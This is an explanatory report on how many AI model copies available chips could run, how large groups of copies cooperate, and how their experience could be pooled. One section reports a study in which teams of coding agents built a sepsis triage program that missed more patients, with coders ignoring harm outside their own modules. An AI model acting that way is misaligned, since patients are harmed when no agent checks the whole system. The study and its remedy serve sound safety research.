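OpenAI has only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an estimate that covers many more, by modelling how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, making up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

The number of copies that could run depends heavily on how much text each one has in its context. For every new token, the chips must read the model's weights and the conversation's key-value cache from memory. One reading of the weights serves all the conversations on a machine, so adding conversations raises total output until the chips reach their maximum calculating speed. But each conversation has its own cache, which grows with its text, and longer texts also take more calculation. In the simplest version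 of Epoch AI's model, a rack of 72 GB200 chips reaches its limit at about 870 conversations if each request contains 8,000 tokens, and at about 130 if each contains 25,000.

Real machines also lose time moving data between chips. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 test runs of Kimi's previous version, which cut the estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. It estimated that all the chips together could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 and 500 million for requests of 128,000. An average request from a coding agent contains about 25,000 tokens, though long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

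The table divides these capacities by the three figures for a working day. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of model ability, so it is reasonable to use GPT-5's token counts for it, though models with similar scores can use different numbers of tokens.

| Text in each request | 240,000 tokens per working day | 800,000 tokens | 8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 7.2 billion workers | 2.2 billion | 216 million |
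| 25,000 tokens | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

The largest figure is over 1,300 times the smallest, even though the chips and model are the same. The top left figure is the least realistic, because it combines short requests with the assumption that the AI uses no more words than a person does when thinking. A person's full day of work usually involves more than 8,000 tokens of documents, code and messages.

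Capacity has grown quickly since then. In May, Epoch AI expected it to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and length of text. Its November figure for agents, the 4.6-fold mentioned earlier, is higher and accounts for memory and communication between chips. Inference depends on these as well as on operations per second, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

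If the capacity for 128,000-token requests grew 4.6-fold over the year after Epoch AI's estimate, it would now be about 2.3 billion tokens a second. That is 25 to 250 million worker-equivalents by the software measure. This update is rough because the starting point covers only two types of chip and the growth rate covers more.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) expect the supply of high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production, so they used projected shipments of that memory to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They multiplied this estimate by the number of agents each chip could run, where an agent is one session of a model running without a break. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of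 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

These are counts of hours, and an agent's hour can be worth much more or much less than a person's. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours to an employee's 40, so the conversion counts it as more than four people regardless of what it produces. The estimate is still useful for showing that the chips for tens of millions of copies of a leading model don't depend on a distant breakthrough, though delays in building data centres could postpone their use.

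### A million copies

The company in the running example has a million copies. At 20 tokens a second each, they produce 1.7 trillion tokens a day. At the average speeds in Epoch AI's world estimate, they would occupy about 3,400 chips with 8,000-token requests, 11,000 with 25,000-token requests and 136,000 with 128,000-token requests. The largest of these figures is only 4% of the GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025.

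A larger model would need more hardware. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price was profit and that Kimi sold at cost. If so, GPT-5.5 used nearly four times as much hardware per token. A million copies of a model like that, working with long texts, might need half a million chips.

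The million copies would do the work of 7.2 million people if a person's daily work takes 240,000 tokens, 2.2 million if it takes 800,000, and 216,000 if it takes 8 million. The estimate depends most on this assumption, h, which changes the number of workers 33-fold, whereas lengthening requests from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens changes the number of chips 12-fold. The cost per token could matter as much over a decade, but a company can measure it on its own machines in an afternoon. Measuring h requires giving the AI a representative set of jobs and checking the results.

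For a whole remote job, h may be near the high end. Eight separate one-hour tasks may be easier than one task that takes all day, because a copy on the longer task has more to keep track of and more chances to go wrong. Tokens used in failed attempts also count. Usage inside technology companies also suggests that h is high. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Many of Meta's tokens probably went on drafts, checks and dead ends. If 800,000 tokens always did a day's work, the average Meta employee would already have had the equivalent of more than one full-time digital colleague.

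### Speed, idle time and competing uses

A million copies at 20 tokens a second and 20,000 copies at 1,000 tokens a second produce the same number of tokens, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The difference would matter to an employer, because the fast copies would finish a long proof or a legal brief much sooner, while the slow ones could answer far more customers at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. At Epoch AI's rate of 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day, each of these copies would think as many words in 24 hours as 237 people do in a working day. "A million copies" could therefore mean anything from a mid-sized city's workforce to more workers than the United States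 has.

The copies would also spend some of their time waiting for a program to run, a colleague to reply or an office to open. If the million copies had work only during an eight-hour day, their output would fall by two thirds, to between 72,000 and 2.4 million worker-equivalents. The company could rent out the chips at night, but customers everywhere tend to want them at the same hours. Anthropic has cut quotas at peak times and offered incentives to use its models at other times.

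Other uses compete for the same chips. Half of Epoch AI's token estimate for OpenAI came from messages that ChatGPT was already sending, so OpenAI could not have put 7 million digital workers on new jobs without taking capacity from its users. The company also needs chips for training and experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to counts that start from a training run on these grounds, because if the copies take over the training cluster to improve AI, there is nowhere left to train the next model. A developer could do one and then the other, but it can't use the whole cluster for both at once.

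Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI found that token processing by Google and by all providers had grown about tenfold in a year, and estimated that software engineers alone might soon want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. For long requests, the upper figure was eight times what the chips in its estimate could supply. Li and Bye, however, warn of a possible glut. If a fifth of the compute in their projection served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but extrapolating their recent growth gives only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

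Both could be right, because customers who would use far more tokens at a low price may not pay for them at today's price. For a count of copies, their earning power matters more. If a company's AI could do any remote job, the company could outbid most other users of chips. Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories, and estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Competing demand limits copies more tightly when they do low-value work.

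### Work the copies can't yet do

The worker-equivalent counts above apply only to tasks the AI can do. If no number of tokens is enough for the AI to do a task, h is infinite and N is zero, however many chips there are. So we can't conclude much about whole jobs from these counts until someone has tested the AI on those jobs.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work similar to the job in the running example. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI when the index first came out. That is fast progress, but a client who gave Fable 5 all of these projects would have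 had to reject about five in six.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks required the models to gather context and use tools, and the staff judged the results by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's summary of the report says that leading models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed on more open-ended ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including newer versions of both leaders, met the standard for an employee.

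The 65% doesn't justify counting a million copies as 650,000 employees. If the missing third of each task is the part that makes the work usable, a person still has to do it, and the number of finished reports depends on how many such people there are. Epoch AI is also one small research organisation, and a call centre or a payroll office might have more well-defined work. A company could already use a very large number of copies for the well-defined parts of a job. In November 2026, though, no copy could do an Epoch AI employee's whole job to Epoch AI's own standard.

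## Estimate what many copies get done together

The counts of worker-equivalents are based on the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work. That holds when each copy has its own task, but not when many copies attempt the same problem, because one success may be enough, or when they divide up one project, because some steps have to wait for others. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, so how well copies work together also affects how capable AI could become.

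### Many separate tasks

If n copies each have their own task and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is np. The copies don't need to cooperate. Doubling the number of copies doubles the expected useful output as long as worthwhile tasks remain and someone can use the answers.

In the largest public example, OpenAI used an unreleased model to write 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems, which it posted on 6 October 2026. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

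OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of all the problems. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. One of the most important results, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the hardest problems may take much more than three hours.

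Calculating p requires the number of failures as well as the number of successes. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October figures suggest that the run used roughly 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute for each problem with progress and 51 hours for each full solution, assuming failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones.

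Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens. At the upper end, 4,000 attempts would take 80 billion tokens, which the million copies in the running example could together produce in a little over an hour. But with one copy per problem, 996,000 copies would be idle, and the 4,000 working copies would each need about 12 days at 20 tokens a second. Extra copies let people pose more problems but don't shorten any one of these attempts.

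Someone also has to check the results. About 42% of them came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians have to read the other proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

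Tasks that start out separate can become connected when copies build on each other's results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three withdrawals came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Another paper in the release, on whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two more of the new results.

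### Many attempts at one task

Suppose k copies try the same problem, and each has a chance p of solving it. One copy fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Copying could make a weak or unreliable system useful. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, 300 give 95%, and 1,000 make it almost certain. A million copies, trying once each, would have a 63% chance of solving a problem that each copy solves only once in a million attempts.

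The formula counts a success even if nobody notices it, so it's only useful where success is easy to recognise. A computer can check a Lean proof, and a programmer can run a test to see whether a bug has gone. But someone looking for the best of 300 business plans may have to read all 300 and could still choose badly.

Even a fairly accurate check can fail when successes are rare. Suppose a million copies each have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a correct answer, and the check accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. It will accept 1,000 correct answers and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. The same check might be good enough for a single attempt at an easy problem.

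The attempts may also all fail on the same problems. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts across a set of problems. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 50 attempts per problem will solve about 99.5% of the problems. But if the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, 50 attempts per problem will still solve only 10%.

Most sets of problems probably fall between these extremes. The share that k attempts will solve is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the problems, where pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i in one attempt. Putting the average success rate into the simple formula gives an upper bound on this share, and often one that is much too high. It therefore can't support a claim that k attempts will solve at least a given share. A better approach is to run, say, 100 attempts on each problem in a sample and count the problems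 that are never solved.

### Mistakes that copies share

Copies can also answer the same question so that someone can average their answers or take a vote. This works well if their mistakes are unrelated, because some answers will be too high and others too low, but it works badly if they all err in the same direction.

Each copy's error can be split into a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. Let r be the correlation between any two copies' errors, which in this simple picture is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Averaging n answers shrinks the individual part but leaves the shared part untouched. The average is then as accurate as the average of

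n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. At a correlation of 0.01, which sounds negligible, a million copies average out errors like about 100 independent ones. A thousand copies already do as well as 91, so the other 999,000 add almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten independent answers, and at 0.5 it is two.

Correlation also matters for separate tasks, because it makes the total number of errors less predictable. Suppose a million copies each process one invoice, with a 1% chance of error. The expected number of errors is 10,000 whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so the total will usually be within a couple of hundred of 10,000. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10,000, so a company might have almost no errors one day and several times the average the next.

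Nobody can determine r by inspecting the model's weights, and it will differ between questions. Copies sample tokens at random, so their answers vary when several answers have similar probabilities, but nearly all copies give the same answer when it is much more probable than the others.

Copies of an AI model acted almost in unison in an experiment on shared servers. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents running on a small OpenAI model each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers. The agents could see how many requests each server had received. In one control test, server A could handle six jobs a round and server B two. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. Groups that could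 not see the request counts finished their jobs sooner.

In another test, server A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. Nine agents each had a job to run in the last round. When they learned that someone had just used A successfully and also had a description of how A could recover, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. A completed six jobs and B completed none, although using both servers could have completed eight. Any one agent could have ensured that its own job was completed by choosing B.

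Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers, without telling them what to do with them. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each received a different one. With two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the groups given different numbers spread their requests across both servers and completed more jobs. An operator may therefore be able to make copies behave more differently by giving them different inputs, though a result from two models doesn't show that this would always work. The experiment measured choices of server, so it doesn't give a value of r for, say, medical or legal judgments. It does suggest that it would be reckless to assume copies with the same instructions and information act independently.

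### One task divided among copies

When copies share out a project, the speed-up depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Let s be the share of a single copy's working time that goes on steps that can't overlap with anything else. If n copies divide the rest perfectly, the project will take s + (1 − s)/n of the original time. The speed-up is therefore

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

This is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, and was first applied to computers with several processors. If 5% of a project must happen in sequence, 19 copies will finish it ten times as fast as one copy, and 1,000 copies will finish it 19.6 times as fast. No number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast, so a project that would take one copy a year will take at least 18 days.

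The limit applies when the project's size and the copies' speed are fixed. Faster copies can shorten a sequential step that involves thinking or writing, but not one that involves waiting for a customer to reply. A company with more copies may also take on bigger projects, such as testing a program on a million cases rather than a thousand, which would make the sequential share of the work smaller.

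OpenAI's agents both divided the work and made repeated attempts to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the equations can develop a singularity, or breakdown, in finite time, settling a problem that had been open for about 90 years. According to the company's timings, quoted in a post by Willison (2026) with the same title, the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it.

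Leech and colleagues give the number of agents as 10,000. If all of them had worked on this problem for the whole 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time for one agent. A single agent might have needed less, since many of the 10,000 may have followed dead ends or repeated each other's work. A late step can also limit the gain. If nobody could speed up the 17 hours of checking, even an instant discovery would have cut the total time only from 105 hours to 17, about sixfold.

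Amdahl's law is optimistic because it assumes that coordination takes no time. If every copy talks to every other, nine copies form 36 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. Managers can reduce this number, but if each manager directs eight others, an organisation of a million copies needs seven levels below the top, and a misunderstanding near the top can affect thousands of copies.

### Experiments with teams of agents

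*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites mixed evidence on whether teams of agents do better than single agents. Simulated consulting and software firms run by teams were more effective than individual agents. But a single agent often did as well as a workflow of several agents of the same kind, and in a controlled study of 260 configurations (Kim and colleagues, 2025), coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks. These results fit the idea that a team helps most when its members can work in parallel.

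Teams may also miss problems that a single agent would have caught. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

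The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the program could not meet both goals. Even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents, but the gap varied widely between models. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's performance alone, or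 from the team's performance on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole sepsis program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Coders in a team tended to work only on their own modules, even when they saw a problem elsewhere. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

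Peer review and group chats didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for everyone and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to roughly the single-agent level for all five models. The lesson is that checking the whole product is a separate job, and adding copies doesn't ensure that any of them will do it. The study doesn't show that teams get less done, since a program that misses more sepsis cases also costs less to run.

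Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that share a resource but work for different people. In 77 scenarios, with up to five models, they compared a single coordinator that serves everyone with a team of agents that each serve one user. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all of their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. The team achieved 30%, or 7% when its agents couldn't communicate. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

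With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause. But if something similar happened among a million copies, a count of running copies would greatly overstate the number doing useful work.

The gap was smaller when four agents had to get software fixes merged before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. Teams rarely dealt with the most valuable fixes first. When the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a team lead began by dropping the least important fix, teams reached 97% with both models.

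Better instructions made an even bigger difference in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% with instructions not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. This shows that a poorly organised team's results can understate what the same agents could do. It doesn't prove that teams are better than the coordinator, because the coordinator didn't get these instructions.

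These agents had different users with competing requests. Copies in one company might do better because they could all have the same goal, though Srinivasan and colleagues also found failures among agents with a shared goal. Neither study tested anything close to a million agents, and the largest teams in the clinic had 52.

### Research and duplicated effort

Growth economists have long dealt with a similar problem in human research. Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as much progress, because some of them pursue the same ideas. A common way to model this is to say that R researchers provide an effective effort of

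R^λ,

where λ is the duplication exponent. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. At 0.5, a million times as many researchers give 1,000 times the effective effort. The result is very sensitive to λ. At 0.75 the same increase gives about 32,000 times the effort, and at 0.25 only 32 times.

The effect of adding copies depends on how much they increase the number of researchers a field already has. If a field with 10,000 human researchers gains a million copies, each as good as one of those researchers, it has 101 times as many researchers as before. At λ = 0.5, its effective effort rises about tenfold. Progress may rise by less if ideas are getting harder to find.

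Copies can duplicate work by attempting the same problem. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1% chance of solving it, about ten will succeed, and nine of those solutions may add little. Spreading the copies over many problems, as OpenAI's October run did, avoids most of this waste.

Human estimates of λ may not carry over to copies. Copies of one model may be more likely than people to have the same idea, as the server experiment suggests, which would make λ lower. But a company can tell each copy which problem to work on, a degree of direction human scientists rarely accept, and this would make λ higher. Copies could also tell each other about dead ends, though how much they would learn from this is a separate question. These effects might not cancel out, so it is safer to try a range of values for λ.

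Directing copies within one company doesn't prevent duplication between companies. Willison recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for almost a year, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems. If several companies each have a million copies and race for the same famous results, much of their work may be redundant.

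### Which work gains most

The table compares 1,000 copies with a million, using illustrative values for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | 1,000 copies | One million copies | Gain from the extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one per copy | 1,000 tasks | 1,000,000 tasks | 1,000-fold |
| Research with a duplication exponent of 0.5 | 32 times one researcher's effort | 1,000 times | 32-fold |
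| Independent attempts with a 1 in 10,000 chance each | 9.5% chance of success | Almost certain success | 10.5-fold |
| Averaged judgments with a correlation of 0.01 | Worth 91 independent ones | Worth 100 | 1.1-fold |
| A project that is 5% sequential | 19.6 times as fast | 20 times as fast | 1.02-fold |

Running many copies helps most with large numbers of separate tasks whose results are easy to check, such as translating documents, moving code to a new programming language when good tests exist, and proving theorems in Lean. It also helps a lot with searches for a rare success that a computer can recognise, such as finding a flaw in a program and showing that an attack works. Copies help much less with a forecast that depends on one shared judgment, or with a project in which each step depends on the last.

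Most remote jobs mix these kinds of work. An accountant may check thousands of separate transactions, search for signs of fraud, wait for a client's answers and then judge whether the accounts as a whole are fair. A million copies could check many clients' transactions at once, but they might not finish any one client's audit much sooner. A million opinions on whether that client's accounts are fair might also be worth little more than a hundred.

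## Estimate what shared experience adds

If each of the million copies works eight hours a day, together they work eight million hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the copies accumulate 4,000 working years of experience every day. This matters most for rare events. One accountant would take 400 years, on average, to come across a kind of fraud that turns up once in 100,000 working days, but a million copies would see it about ten times a day.

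The 4,000-year figure is based on counting a copy's hour as equal to a person's. At 20 tokens a second, a copy produces 576,000 tokens in eight hours, which is between 7% of a person's working day and 2.4 working days, depending on the task. The total could therefore be as low as 290 years or as high as 9,600. A bigger problem is that the figure counts experience whether or not anything is learned from it. What one copy works out stays in its own conversation until someone passes it on, and every way of passing it on loses something.

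### Written notes and shared memory

The simplest way for copies to share experience is to pass on text. When a copy finishes a task, it writes down what worked, and software adds the note to another copy's context when a similar task comes up. The weights don't change, so a lesson can take effect immediately, and people can read the notes and delete bad ones. Notes can also pass between different models. *Agent KB* (2025) describes a store of experience that agents can use even if they didn't build it. But a note contains only what the copy that wrote it noticed and could put into words.

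Stored experience has produced large gains on some tasks. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Agent Workflow Memory, a system that extracts reusable procedures from successful attempts, improved success at web navigation by 24.6%. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents stored short lessons from feedback on their work. When the feedback gave the right solution after a failure, one model's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

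Researchers disagree about how much to condense the experience. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that raw records can be noisy or too tied to their original context, and favours general strategies. But in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues found that raw records did better. They ran agents through sequences of related tasks in six fields, such as forecasting sales and querying an unfamiliar database, and measured how much of the possible improvement the agents gained from experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with the full record of earlier tasks in its context, and 18.2% with its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 8.6% with a playbook of lessons. The playbook also cost more than three times as much to run. One commercial memory system, Mem0, roughly matched the full record.

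Nobody could give every copy the full records of a million others, though. Even if each copy wrote only one 200-token note a day, a day's notes would total 200 million tokens, 200 times what DeepSeek-V4 can hold in context. Software would have to choose which notes each copy sees. Storing each lesson only once would help. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reports that Agent Workflow Memory's store grows with the variety of procedures rather than the number of attempts, while another system's store grows quickly with experience and gives the model many more tokens to process.

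### Training on pooled records

Developers can also collect records of what the copies did and how it turned out, train one model on all the records, and give every copy the new weights. Google tried this with robots. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes robots that each ran a copy of the same neural network, with some random variation added to their movements. The robots sent their actions and results to a central server, which improved the network and sent it back. In one experiment, a person first guided each robot's arm to open a different door. After a couple of hours of practice, the shared network could open doors, including one with a handle that none of the robots had seen. A robot practising alone on one door might have learned a movement that worked only there.

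Cursor frequently updates its coding model through the same loop, using interactions with users instead of doors. Each round starts with billions of tokens from these interactions. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal from users is noisy, so training makes progress only with large batches.

A model can learn poorly from records of someone else's actions. If it trains on an expert's records, it sees only the situations the expert got into, so after making a mistake of its own, it may face a situation the records don't cover and make another. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not simply training a general model on specialists' records. Even a model's own records become outdated as its weights change. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) varied how long records stayed in use. With one training method, results improved as the limit rose to 25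 weight updates, but training became unstable when the limit was 50.

This problem affects identical copies less than people. A person may lack the abilities that a colleague's experience depends on, but one copy's record shows the kinds of mistakes the others would make too. Copies lose this advantage as their weights diverge.

### Averaging and merging weights

Some records can't leave the place that produced them, such as a hospital. In *federated learning*, each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in its weights to a central server. If n copies start from the same weights θ, and copy i calculates a change Δᵢ, the new weights are

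θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n.

If each copy takes one small training step on an equal share of the data, the combined result is the same as one step on all the data. If the copies train separately for longer, they diverge and this is no longer true.

In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) reviewed research from the preceding years and imagined many independent agents that keep learning and exchange data, weight changes or parts of their models. Such a group could learn faster than a single agent, and when one agent made a dangerous mistake, the others could learn to avoid it. But if thousands of agents broadcast everything they learn, much of it may be redundant, and the group's advantage may shrink once it has learned all the available tasks.

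Soltoggio and colleagues had small devices in mind, such as those on robots and spacecraft, where weights can take up less space than the images and other data they were learned from. With large language models, the text takes up less space than the weights. If a million copies each sent a full set of changes to a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would send about a million terabytes, while the text they produce in eight hours would fit into two or three terabytes. Developers can send much less by training only an *adapter*, a small add-on to the weights. Still, a company that is allowed to see the records has little reason to average weights instead.

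*Merging* combines models after they have trained separately for a long time. If specialist k has weights θₖ, the simplest method adds up all the changes since the specialists split from the original model:

θ + (θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θₖ − θ).

Adding two specialists' weight changes to one model takes almost no compute, but the changes may conflict because the specialists may have changed the same weights for different purposes. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that adding a maths specialist's changes and a coding specialist's changes to a model with seven billion weights left it worse than the maths specialist on AIME25, a test of competition maths. Other methods, which *Open-MOPD* (2026) reviews, keep parts of each specialist separate and send each token to the most suitable parts. This avoids the conflict but makes the model larger.

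### Distilling specialists into one model

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate others. In the version that developers now use to combine specialists, the student attempts a problem, and a specialist computes the probability it would have assigned to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. Because the student writes the attempt, the training covers situations that its own mistakes lead to.

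Several developers adopted this method in 2026. The makers of Solar Open 2 distilled twelve specialists, each with 250 billion weights, into one model. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers had struggled to train one model by trial and error on several fields at once, so they trained specialists and distilled them. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) aims to keep every specialist's abilities in a model no larger than any one of them. Combining specialists can often add a lot because they have different strengths. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), each specialist was best in its own field and behind the others elsewhere.

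The student may not gain equally in every field. According to *Open-MOPD*, this can happen when answers are longer in one field than another, or when the student starts further behind one specialist than another. *Branch and Consolidate* finds that the student has more difficulty using a specialist's guidance when the two favour different next tokens. The makers of Solar Open 2 chose to match the specialists reliably, giving up the chance of surpassing them.

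Distilling a million specialists would be a much larger task than distilling twelve, so the company in the example would probably pool its copies' records by field, train a specialist for each field, such as tax or payroll, and then distil those specialists.

### How much of the 4,000 years counts

Many copies would spend the day on tasks that other copies already know how to do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, argues that as experience accumulates, the main challenge shifts from collecting more of it to choosing which experiences to learn from. Even when repetition helps, each repetition adds less than the last. For example, a million times as much data on whether customers reply to an email makes the estimated reply rate only 1,000 times as precise.

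Feedback can be weak or late. A coding agent can run a test and see at once whether its program works. But podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that nobody can rerun a court case or an election thousands of times to learn which action made the difference, and the result may not come for months or years. Customers may also refuse to share their records, and some lessons, such as where one company files its invoices, are useless anywhere else.

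The table applies these four discounts to the 4,000 years. All of the percentages are invented.

| Share of experience that is | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the other copies | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Clear enough to learn from | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Available for sharing | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Useful to other customers | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Useful experience per day | 40 hours | 8 years | 400 years |

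The high case is 20,000 times the low one, so the 4,000-year figure is of little use by itself. The discounts may also be linked, since the unusual cases that other copies would learn most from may be the ones customers most want to keep private. But even in the low case, every copy would benefit from an extra week of varied, useful experience each day, which no human employee can get. A company could narrow the range by sampling its records and checking how often a lesson from one customer helps with another's work.

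### Can notes replace learning in the weights?

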